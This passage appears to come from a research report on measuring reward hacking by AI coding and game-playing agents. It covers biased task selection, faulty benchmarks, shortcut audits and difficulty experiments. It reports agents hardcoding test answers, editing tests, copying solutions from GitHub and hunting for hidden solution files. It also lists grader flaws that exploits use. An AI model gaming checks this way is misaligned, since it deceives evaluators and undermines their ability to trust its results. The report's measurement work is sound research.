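Models can also cheat less on harder tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models on an arithmetic game in which a model could find the right expression or tamper with the files that defined and checked the problem. The models first learned from example solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for passing the check. Several learned to cheat in most of their answers.

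The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. For each problem they showed the model up to three tests and kept the rest hidden. They counted a solution as a hack if it copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer designed to pass them. The rates below are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests:

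| Model after training | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

All three models had lower hacking rates on the harder benchmark. The problems in both benchmarks came with visible tests that a model could exploit, so shortcut availability can't easily explain the difference. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the greater difficulty made hacks harder to carry out successfully. If so, two task sets can offer equally many shortcuts and still differ in how easy those shortcuts are to use.

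The drop is more striking because the rate is the share of passing solutions that are hacks. Fewer honest solutions pass on hard problems, so this share should have risen if cheating had remained just as easy. Instead, for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the ratio of hacks to other passing solutions fell about sixfold, from roughly 0.7 to 0.11.

Khalifa and colleagues did not test their explanation, and it isn't obvious why copying three expected answers should be much harder when the underlying problem is hard. The models may have tried to cheat less often on LeetCodeDataset, or they may have tried as often and failed more. The rates can't distinguish these possibilities because they exclude solutions that failed the visible tests. The researchers had a good reason to exclude them, because a model that failed every test would otherwise appear perfectly honest. The models were also small, had learned to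 cheat in training, and answered in a single response, so the result may not carry over to frontier agents.

Harder tasks don't always make a model look worse. If an evaluator gave HumanEval to Qwen3-8B and the harder LeetCodeDataset to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the measured cheating rates would be 17% and 10%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would look more honest. But when both models worked on HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated more than twice as often as Qwen3-8B.

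The direction of the bias can also depend on what the evaluator counts. Thaman and AISI count attempts to cheat, whereas Khalifa and colleagues count only hacks that pass the visible tests. On the audited tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, an evaluator who counted attempts would find plenty of misconduct, while one who counted only exploits that earned credit would find none. If a weaker model had a few successful exploits on short tasks with poorly protected graders, a stronger model tested on the long tasks could look worse when attempts are counted and better when only successful exploits are.

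Evaluators therefore can't correct a capability-matched comparison by assuming that the harder task set inflated the stronger model's cheating rate. They have to measure the direction and size of the bias for the task sets and definition of cheating they are using.

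## How choosing tasks by success rate brings in faulty and exploitable ones

If an evaluator gives each model the tasks it finds hard, the sets can differ in content even when all the tasks come from one pool with the same kinds of grader, tools and permissions. A model may fail a task because the work is difficult or because the task is faulty. Better models fail less often because of difficulty, so faulty tasks make up a larger share of their failures.

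### Why a stronger model's failures include more faulty tasks

Suppose a pool has 1,000 tasks, and 50 of them (5%) are impossible to pass honestly, for example because a test checks for something missing from the instructions. A weaker model and a stronger one, both working honestly, fail all 50. Of the 950 sound tasks, the weaker model fails 60% and the stronger one 20%.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
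|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks failed | 570 | 190 |
| Faulty tasks failed | 50 | 50 |
| All failures | 620 | 240 |
| Faulty share of failures | 8% | 21% |

If a share *f* of the pool is faulty and a model fails a share *m* of the sound tasks, the faulty share of its failures is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *m*). That share rises as *m* falls. For a model that failed only 5% of the sound tasks, about half of all failures would be on faulty ones. In January 2026, METR described an extreme case. If broken tasks kept every model's score at 98%, its method would estimate a length of zero for the tasks that models complete 99% of the time.

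If "hard for this model" means that the model fails the task, the proportion of faulty tasks is about two and a half times as high in the stronger model's set as in the weaker model's. The imbalance remains at a target success rate of 50%. If half of each set were tasks the model passes and half were tasks it fails, about 4% of the weaker model's tasks and 10% of the stronger model's would be faulty.

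Task sets with a 50% success rate can contain many tasks that a model never passes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, which is around the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Any task that an agent can't honestly pass would be among those GPT-5 always failed.

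A stricter evaluator might look at each task separately and keep only those that the model passes in, say, 30% to 70% of runs. This would exclude impossible tasks if the model never cheated. But if the evaluator counted passes obtained by cheating as successes, an impossible task could qualify because the model cheated its way to a pass in about half of its runs.

### Cheating on ambiguous problems in EvilGenie

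*EvilGenie* suggests that models behave differently on faulty tasks than on sound ones, so even a few extra faulty tasks could matter. Gabor and colleagues built the benchmark from 154 problems rated "hard" in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent gets a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent can read and edit all of these files, so it can hardcode the expected answers or change the tests. To detect this, the researchers hold back some test cases, and a person reviews runs that the automated checks flag.

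Nine of the problems are ambiguous. In some, several answers are correct but the grader accepts only one, and in others, some test cases contradict the problem statement. An agent may guess the expected answer if that answer follows a rule, such as coming first in alphabetical order. But some expected answers are arbitrary, so an agent has practically no way to pass without hardcoding them or changing the tests.

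The table shows how often three coding agents hardcoded answers:

| Agent | 145 unambiguous problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, since 44.4% is four problems and 22.2% is two. The difference between ambiguous and unambiguous problems is much firmer: the three agents together hardcoded answers in 9 of 27 runs on ambiguous problems and 4 of 435 on the others. The researchers found two of the nine ambiguous problems while reviewing runs, which may have drawn their attention to problems where agents had cheated. But even if all three agents had hardcoded answers to both, the rate on the other seven would still be 3 in 21, or 14%, compared with about 1% on the unambiguous problems.

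Every problem came with the same kinds of files, so shortcut availability was 100% in both groups and only the use rate differed. Gabor and colleagues also note that some of this conduct may be reasonable, such as when an agent "fixes" the tests for an ambiguous problem so that they accept every correct answer. They found much more hardcoding than *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark with deliberately broken tests, and suggest that models may be more likely to hardcode an alternative correct answer than a wrong one.

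Their results also show what would have happened if an evaluator had given each agent only the problems it found hard. Codex was the better programmer, honestly solving 77% of the unambiguous problems against Claude Code's 42%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded, all 154 problems | 5 (3.2%) | 6 (3.9%) |
| Problems not honestly solved | 40 | 92 |
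| Ambiguous problems among these | 7 (17.5%) | 8 (8.7%) |
| Hardcoded, problems not honestly solved | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 6 of 92 (6.5%) |
| Hardcoded, unambiguous problems not honestly solved | 1 of 33 (3.0%) | 3 of 84 (3.6%) |

On the full set, Claude Code hardcoded answers slightly more often than Codex. On the problems each agent failed to solve honestly, Codex's rate was almost twice Claude Code's. Without the ambiguous problems, Claude Code's rate was again slightly higher. The shares of ambiguous problems, 17.5% and 8.7%, are close to the 21% and 8% in the invented pool.

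With so few cases, we can't tell from these differences which agent is more inclined to cheat. The calculation also uses the same runs to choose the tasks and to measure cheating. A hardcoded run never counts as an honest solution, so it always stays in the selected set, while honest successes drop out. This raises the cheating rate for both agents, and raises it more for the one with more honest successes. An evaluator can avoid this by using one batch of runs to choose tasks and another to measure cheating.

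### How common faulty tasks are

The 5% in the invented pool is a conservative figure. Epoch AI estimated that roughly 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were invalid, and later audits of coding benchmarks have found more.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, 16% of the whole benchmark would be faulty. An evaluator who selected the tasks o3 found hard would have chosen a set in which most tasks were faulty.

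OpenAI then recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later repaired or removed 480 tasks. That number overstates how many were unfair, because many of the repairs changed only the files that run and grade the tests. But in 156 tasks, or 21% of the 731, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions left out or contradicted.

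*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 125 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that no agent had passed in an ordinary run. In 14 of them, the task author's own solution failed. Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures in another 8, and 4 more had graders that an agent could bypass. In total, 26 tasks (21%) had an identified problem. The records didn't show whether anyone could solve a further 21. The remaining 78 passed the checks, although 53 of those had only one recorded run of the task author's solution.

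Two of the tasks had a zero success rate for different reasons. Agents failed one in all 33 runs, typically after producing about 275,000 tokens of output, even though its author's solution worked. On the other, all 18 runs broke down for technical reasons before the agent had done any substantial work. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would call both tasks equally hard.

Auditors often start with the tasks that models fail, so they may find more faults there partly because they check those tasks more closely. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks without seeing any model's attempts. Claude reported major faults in 20.6% of agent tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks and 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks. People checked 56 of these major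 findings and fully confirmed 73%, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

If 20% of the invented pool were faulty instead of 5%, faulty tasks would make up 29% of the weaker model's failures and 56% of the stronger model's. Most tasks that looked hard for the stronger model would then be impossible for it to pass honestly.

Different selection rules may also bring in different faults. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues studied tasks that Terminal-Bench's reviewers had rejected. Agents passed 64% of runs on the tasks rejected as too easy, 41% on those with hackable graders and 17% on those with ambiguous or incomplete instructions. Choosing tasks that a model nearly always fails may therefore bring in ambiguous ones, which increase the pressure to cheat. Hackable graders, which give the model an opportunity to do so, may be more common among tasks chosen because it passes them about half the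 time. These figures are averages over many agents and tasks, so the pattern might not hold for a particular model.

### When cheating counts as success

Shortcuts can also distort the success rate that an evaluator uses for matching. Suppose a model has the following results, again invented:

| | Eight-hour tasks | Sixteen-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Passes by honest work | 50% | 30% |
| Passes by cheating | 10% | 20% |
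| All passes | 60% | 50% |

An evaluator who wants a 50% success rate will choose the sixteen-hour tasks if every pass counts, but the eight-hour tasks if only honest passes count. The same model has a measured cheating rate of 20% on the sixteen-hour tasks and 10% on the eight-hour tasks. Counting every pass gives harder tasks to the models that cheat most successfully, and those tasks give them more reason to cheat. It can therefore exaggerate a real difference in disposition between two models.

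METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the error in matching could be. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. The lower estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and Transformer puts it roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6. METR doubted that Sol was far ahead of other leading models, partly because of its other benchmark scores, so 270 hours is hard to believe as a measure of what Sol can do without cheating.

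An evaluator who accepted the highest figure would look for tasks that take a person more than six working weeks. METR's suite contained no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the evaluator would have to write new ones, and no previous model would have exposed their faults.

Coding benchmarks have had the same problem on a larger scale. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks amount to about 16 percentage points on the benchmark. Chance variation between runs probably explains little of this drop. In a separate repair of the same benchmark, which Dan and colleagues cite, blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

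Blocking the network doesn't help if a model has already learned the solution in training, though private tasks reduce this risk. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that its description didn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was working on. The model broke no rule, but its success still made the task look easier than it would be for an equally skilled model without that memory.

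### Matching on honest success

Evaluators should match models on how often they succeed honestly. Counting every cheating run as a failure, as METR normally does, measures this poorly because it assumes that the model couldn't have done the work without cheating. On SWE-Bench Pro, it would have denied the model credit for the 237 tasks whose solutions held up without GitHub. A model that cheats to save effort would then get tasks that are too easy for it and might look better behaved than it would on properly matched tasks.

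Discarding the cheating runs can leave a sample that overrepresents easier work, because models may cheat most on the hardest tasks. When METR discarded these runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data left on several informative long tasks.

A better approach is to choose each model's tasks by its success rate on hardened versions, which close the known shortcuts but leave the intended work unchanged. The evaluator can then measure conduct in fresh runs on the original versions. Someone still has to check the hardened runs for cheating, because a model may find a shortcut that nobody knew about. An "honest pass" can also involve cheating, because Lue Chee Lip and colleagues use the term for any pass in a run whose prompt didn't invite the agent to cheat.

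### Checking that someone can solve each task

The simplest checks are to run the author's solution, which should pass, and an empty submission, which should fail. Running the author's solution several times can reveal a grader that gives inconsistent results.

An author's solution can pass even when the task is unfair, however, because the author knows what the tests require. *ProgramBench*, for instance, asks agents to recreate a program by reading limited documentation and trying the program out. A forum post, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, points out that the tests for one program cover two commands that the documentation doesn't mention. The original program has both commands, so running it against the tests wouldn't reveal the gap.

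Dan and colleagues used a stricter check for the instructions they repaired. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. They added the repaired instructions to the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours, which is feasible for a benchmark of several hundred tasks.

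Reading failed runs helps to find the tasks that most need such a check. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for task writers, advises asking whether agents failed at the part that the writer expected to be hard. It also treats it as a warning sign when several agents reach the same wrong answer or when a small hint greatly changes the success rate. Failure on tasks that seem small is another reason to look closer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that no agent had solved, although each needed at most ten changes to a single file. Small changes can still be hard to work out, so this alone doesn't prove that the tasks are faulty.

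Evaluators should apply the same checks to every model's set. If they examined only the stronger model's failures and removed the faulty tasks, they would leave the faults in the weaker model's set and might bias the comparison the other way.

### Reporting how few hard tasks remain

Careful checking can leave very few tasks that are hard for a strong model. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, failing only four. An evaluator who wanted a set with a 50% success rate could therefore include at most eight tasks, four that it failed and four that it solved. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2%, so the same rule would allow about 164 tasks.

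Long tasks are scarce as well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR has since used newer and harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

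A published comparison should therefore report how many tasks each model's set contains at each length, how many of them passed the solvability checks, and whether their lengths were measured or estimated. The number of runs can make a small set look larger than it is. METR normally runs each task six times, so five long tasks would produce thirty runs. If one of the five were faulty, it would account for a fifth of the runs, and running every task more times would not change that share.

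## Recording the shortcuts in each task before comparing models

To estimate shortcut availability, *p* in the formula *p* × *r*, evaluators have to look for shortcuts in the tasks themselves, preferably before either model runs. Inferring availability from the tested model's own cheating is circular. Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks once, and the first cheats on 20 and the second on 4. If a task counts as having an open shortcut only when the tested model used one, *p* is 20% for the first model and 4% for the second, and *r* is 100% for both. The decomposition would then attribute the whole gap in cheating to the tasks, although both models attempted the same ones.

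### What counts as a shortcut

Under NIST's definition, a model cheats if it undermines a measurement by exploiting a gap between a task's purpose and its implementation, regardless of what the model understood. This definition works well for counting shortcuts because an evaluator can judge from the task alone whether a way of earning credit would defeat the task's purpose, but can't know in advance what a model will understand.

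The same rule is less suitable for judging the model. In CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a server's software and prove it by causing a specific effect, such as making the server stop responding. CAISI, the centre within NIST that ran the tests, found that several models had caused the effect without using the flaw, for example by overloading the server. The requirement to use the flaw wasn't in their instructions. Those runs were worthless as a measure of hacking skill, and they are ambiguous evidence of disposition because a model could reasonably have thought that any way of stopping the server was acceptable.

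Researchers studying disposition therefore also have to determine, for each run, whether the model had good reason to know that the evaluator didn't want it to take the shortcut. This affects which runs count towards *r* but doesn't change *p*. A forecast of harm doesn't need this distinction, since a misunderstanding can do as much damage as a deliberate violation.

Evaluators disagree about what evidence shows that an agent exploited a shortcut deliberately. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show its purpose. It accepts the agent's stated reasoning as supporting evidence but never requires it, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal. It records ambiguous cases separately and lists eleven borderline ones that it did not count. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* relies more on reasoning,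 citing models that acknowledged the rules of a game before breaking them. It also treats repetition as a sign of intent, since models that had cheated once almost always did so again. Repetition is good evidence against a random mistake, but a model that had misread the rules would also keep breaking them.

Agents can also do things that few users would want but that aren't cheating by NIST's definition. For example, Gabor and colleagues describe agents deleting test files after the tests had run. This gains the agents nothing and leaves the measurement intact.

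The best remedy is to remove the ambiguity before the runs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that prompts state all the rules the evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench banned looking up any additional vulnerability details online, although its staff thought it reasonable for an agent to download the software's source code. The new prompt allows that download, forbids looking up analyses of the flaw, and warns that causing the effect by other means will count as a failure, so a model that still overloads the server has broken a stated rule.

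### A record for each task

After choosing a counting rule, the evaluator lists what an agent could do in each task. The table does this for the two invented tasks introduced at the start, writing a program to check dates and training a model on a dataset. The numbers of steps are also invented.

| | Easy task: check dates | Hard task: train a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | Instructions, file of dates | Instructions, dataset, checking script |
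| What it can write | Its own program | Everything in the workspace except the script |
| What it can reach | Nothing outside the sandbox | A server for installing software |
| Is the scoring visible? | No | Yes |
| Does an honest solution exist? | Yes, a second engineer solved it | Yes, a second engineer solved it |
| Known shortcuts | None found | Report invented accuracy figures |
| Steps, honest route | 6 | 40 |
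| Steps the shortcut saves | – | 35 |
| Do the instructions forbid it? | – | No |

The tasks differ in almost every row, and only the number of honest steps is closely related to difficulty. An evaluator who saw this table before running the comparison could hide the script, forbid invented figures, or at least expect the model with the hard task to look worse.

The row on what the agent can reach is easy to get wrong. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software. The benchmark's documentation didn't make clear whether agents should have this access, and CAISI later learned from other evaluators' logs that they had run it without. Agents can use internet access to look up newer versions of the code, so two laboratories could have published *p* for the same 500 tasks from environments that offered different shortcuts.

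*Good Benchmarks* requires a reference solution to work from the same information as the agent, so a pass by the task's author isn't enough to show that an agent can solve the task honestly. If the task is to diagnose a faulty system, the solution should investigate the system before fixing it. A solution that goes straight to the fix may depend on something only the author knew, and an agent without that knowledge may have no honest way to pass.

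The last row is relevant to the second question about intent. If the instructions forbid a shortcut in the hard set but don't mention a similar one in the easy set, the same conduct is stronger evidence against the stronger model than against the weaker one. Evaluators should use the same wording in both sets wherever the same rule applies.

An evaluator who plants the shortcuts can fill in much of the record exactly. But the automatic detection in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), for instance, catches only the planted shortcuts.

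### Measuring temptation separately from difficulty

The number of steps a shortcut saves is a rough measure of how tempting it is. Research on robots suggests that such a measure can give an evaluator information that difficulty doesn't. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested language models on 12,279 planning tasks. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can leave the knife on the table or put it in a drawer, which takes more actions but keeps the knife away from the child.

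The researchers define a task's safety effort as how many more actions a safe reference plan takes than an unsafe one that also reaches the goal. Planning software produces both plans, so the figure doesn't depend on how any tested model behaves. A typical task takes about five actions, and its safe plan needs one more than the unsafe plan. The figure can be negative, as when food is already at the right temperature and the unsafe plan has the robot reheat it while the safe plan is to serve it as it is.

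Zhang and colleagues then ran seven models on every task and measured each task's difficulty by the share of models that failed it. They measured difficulty separately for reaching the goal, for reaching it safely, and for avoiding danger whether or not the plan would have worked. The table compares the tasks that all seven models failed with those that none failed, using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

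| | Failing to reach the goal | Failing to reach it safely | Failing to avoid danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety effort | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Length of the reference plan | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

Longer plans were mainly associated with failure to reach the goal. Greater safety effort was associated with dangerous plans and had almost no association with whether models could reach the goal. An evaluator can therefore record plan length and safety effort separately and check whether two task sets differ in one or both.

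However, safety effort doesn't measure only temptation. The researchers didn't tell the models which actions were dangerous, so a model that left the knife on the table may have overlooked the child rather than preferred the shorter plan. Oversight is a less likely explanation when an agent invents accuracy figures it never measured.

The two properties may also be harder to separate in agent tasks. A shortcut that skips the whole job saves more steps on an eight-hour task than on a one-hour task. To separate the effect of temptation from that of length, an evaluator needs some long tasks where the shortcut saves little, for example because it skips only the final check.

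### Searching for shortcuts automatically

A person can fill in most of the record by reading the task's files, but this is slow for hundreds of tasks, and weaknesses in a grader are easy to miss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game*, offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for people and a system called BenchJack, in which a coding agent performs the audit. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then looks for eight recurring flaws:

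- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can get at the answers.
- The grader runs code that the agent supplies.
- Wording in the agent's answer can sway an AI judge.
- The grader accepts loose text matches.
- The scoring skips checks it should make.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need.

Finally, the auditing agent tries to build a working exploit, using only the information and actions available to a model in a real run. This step shows which flaws a model could use to earn credit. An unnecessary internet connection, for example, does no harm if nothing useful is online.

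The audit found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. On nine of the benchmarks, the exploits got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, they succeeded on 300 of 903 tasks.

The first round of benchmark patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but a new audit often found others, and only four patches cut the exploitable share by more than half. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, up to three rounds of auditing and patching brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them. All but AgentBench had started near 100%. The other benchmarks had weaknesses in their basic design, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment. An evaluator who patches a task should therefore audit it again before recording the shortcut as closed.

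Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. If the easy and hard sets both come from a benchmark with a flaw that affects every task, *p* is 100% for both and the availability part of the decomposition is zero, even if the hard tasks contain many more shortcuts or much more obvious ones. If only the hard set comes from such a benchmark, a single design error could raise its *p* from 20% to 100%. The record should therefore list benchmark-wide shortcuts separately from those in individual tasks.

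Auditors can find shortcuts in individual tasks by telling models to cheat and seeing where they succeed. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this in more than 40,000 trials on the 1,860 command-line tasks mentioned earlier and found 395 candidate tasks. After further trials, spot checks by people and automated classification, they confirmed that 331 were exploitable. In most of the exploiting runs, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but did no real work, so the usual weakness was a grader that checked too little.

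The share of exploitable tasks ranged from 13% in one source benchmark to 24% in another. If an evaluator took easy tasks from the first and hard tasks from the second, shortcuts would be almost twice as common in the hard set, even if the evaluator changed no permissions.

Totals also depend on how auditors confirm and count their findings. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* and Bercovich and colleagues both report 3,632 exploiting runs, but the former counts 409 exploitable tasks (22%) and the latter 331 (18%). *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) puts the share at 16% of 1,968 tasks, a total that counts 108 tasks twice because the source benchmarks overlap. None of these differences is large, but an evaluator who used one rule for the easy set and another for the hard set could create a gap of several percentage points between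 them.

### Confirming that a shortcut is real

Some of the shortcuts that an auditor reports are actually correct solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong patches that would still pass the tests on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its patches passed on 14 tasks, but on three of those the only passing patches were the correct fix. Rajan found this by comparing each patch with the reference solution, first line by line and then by running both on the same inputs. Excluding those three tasks lowered the exploitable share from 28.6% to 22.4%.

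A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a reasonable alternative. When Rajan counted only differences on cases that the bug report described, the share fell to 8.2%. An evaluator can use either way of counting, as long as it is the same for both task sets.

Graders can also be checked without an attacker. Rajan took the correct outputs of 40 scientific tasks, spoiled them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. An AI agent that Rajan had told to find shortcuts had attempted four of those five tasks and failed on all four. The two methods complement each other, since spoiled outputs reveal errors that a grader misses and an attacker reveals which gaps an agent can exploit.

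### Why an audit gives only a lower bound

An audit can show that a task has a shortcut, but a clean result means only that this auditor didn't find one. When Rajan audited the same 49 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the share found exploitable rose from 22.4% to an average of 57.8% over three runs. Pooling the three runs raised it to 71%. Rajan therefore concludes that such a rate depends on both the tests and the attacker.

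The hardening study found a similar spread on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in their original state. The table shows the share of tasks that each model exploited at least once after being told to cheat:

| Attacking model | Without the grader's code | With the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% | 100% |

The models differed greatly when they had to discover the weaknesses themselves, but hardly at all when they could read the code. Much of the difference therefore came from finding the shortcuts, not using them. Showing the auditor the code comes closest to counting every open shortcut, but it also includes some that an agent would never find in an ordinary run. And if *p* is close to 100% in both sets, it no longer helps to distinguish the sets. Evaluators should report the figures both with and without access to the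 code.

An auditor model also has to cheat when instructed to. In the final trials for *Terminal Wrench*, all three models had instructions to avoid the intended solution. Claude Opus 4.6 nevertheless solved the task legitimately in 42% of its trials, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who relied on Opus alone could mistake its legitimate solutions for evidence that the tasks were secure. Using several auditors reduces this risk, and it is safer to choose auditors that are not among the models being compared.

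Some shortcuts can be used only by a model skilled enough to find them. In CAISI's logs for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with published solutions, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by finding the answers online. The answers were available to every model with an internet connection, so the shortcut counts towards *p* for all of them, and failing to find it lowers a model's *r*. Recording the weakest auditor that found each shortcut can indicate how much skill it takes to find.

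The undercount may also be worse for hard tasks than for easy ones. An auditor can prove that a grader accepts a wrong answer only by getting one past it. Over its three runs, Sonnet 5.5 got some patch past the tests on 39 of the 49 tasks, and 35 of those 39 were exploitable. The ten tasks where no patch passed may be secure, or they may have been too hard for this auditor even to cheat on. A set chosen to challenge a frontier model could contain many more tasks like those ten.

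Suppose an audit finds shortcuts in 80% of the easy tasks that have one, but in only 40% of the hard tasks that have one. In the running example, the measured *p* would be 16% instead of 20% for the easy set, and 24% instead of 60% for the hard set. Dividing the overall unsafe-action rates by these figures would give use rates of 12.5% for the weaker model and 15% for the stronger one. The true rates are 10% and 6%, so the error would reverse the ranking.

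Evaluators can avoid this by calculating *r* only from runs on tasks where the audit found a shortcut. If those tasks are typical of the rest, the use rates are again 10% and 6%. Cheating on the remaining tasks counts toward *q*, the unsafe-action rate on tasks without a known shortcut. Some of this cheating will be attempts that could never have worked, as when models in CAISI's logs edited test files that the scoring system restored before grading.

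Some of it will succeed, though, and will reveal shortcuts that the audit missed. Adding these to *p* immediately would bring back the circularity, because the model that cheats more would expose more of them. The evaluator should instead search both task sets for the newly discovered kind of shortcut, then publish the revised *p* beside the original.

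## Making tasks harder while leaving the shortcuts alone

An evaluator can measure difficulty pressure directly by taking a task with known shortcuts and making only the honest work harder. If the same model then cheats more often, the increase must come from the difficulty. Two benchmarks from 2026 come close to this design. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* makes three simple games harder in five steps, with planted shortcuts at every step. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* by Thaman has standard and hard versions of realistic computer work. Cheating rose with difficulty in both, but neither experiment changed only the difficulty.

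### Three games with planted shortcuts

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* builds its benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, on an open-source collection of text games for language models. A software wrapper around each game adds a small imitation file system. The agent can make a move in the game or use a file command, such as listing a folder or reading a file, and every action passes through the wrapper. For each planted shortcut, a fixed rule takes the agent's situation and action and returns 1 if the action uses the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. Each run is therefore labeled automatically, without a person or language model having to read the transcript.

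In the difficulty experiment, every game had two shortcuts. The file system contained a file with the solution, and opening that file counted as a hack. The file system also contained the game's source code, which had a bug the agent could exploit.

| Game | Planted bug | Levels, easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle: guess a five-letter word | The game fills in the missing letters of a short guess from the secret word | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 guesses |
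| Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time | The game lets a larger disk go on a smaller one | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 disks |
| 15-Puzzle: slide numbered tiles into order | The game lets any two neighbouring tiles swap places | 5, 15, 25, 35, 50 random moves to shuffle the board |

Five models played each game ten times at each level, for 750 runs in all. They were OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty.

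Ten games per level are too few to estimate one model's hacking rate on one game precisely. If a model hacked in three of its ten games, its true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The overall pattern is more reliable because each level has 150 games across the models, and a steady rise over five levels is less likely to be due to chance than a difference between two levels.

Pressure in the prompt seemed to affect the same models much less than the difficulty of the game did. In a separate experiment with these three games, the researchers promised some agents rewards for winning and threatened to punish them for losing, and told others that a different model would replace them if they failed. The effect on hack rates was marginal, and Claude and Gemini hacked less when the stakes were higher.

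The models' reasoning sometimes shows how difficulty leads to a hack. In one game of Wordle, Gemini had one guess left, judged that it probably wouldn't deduce the word, and began looking through the system files for it. In another, Gemini decided not to use the short-guess bug because that would break the rules, but still investigated where the program stored the secret word.

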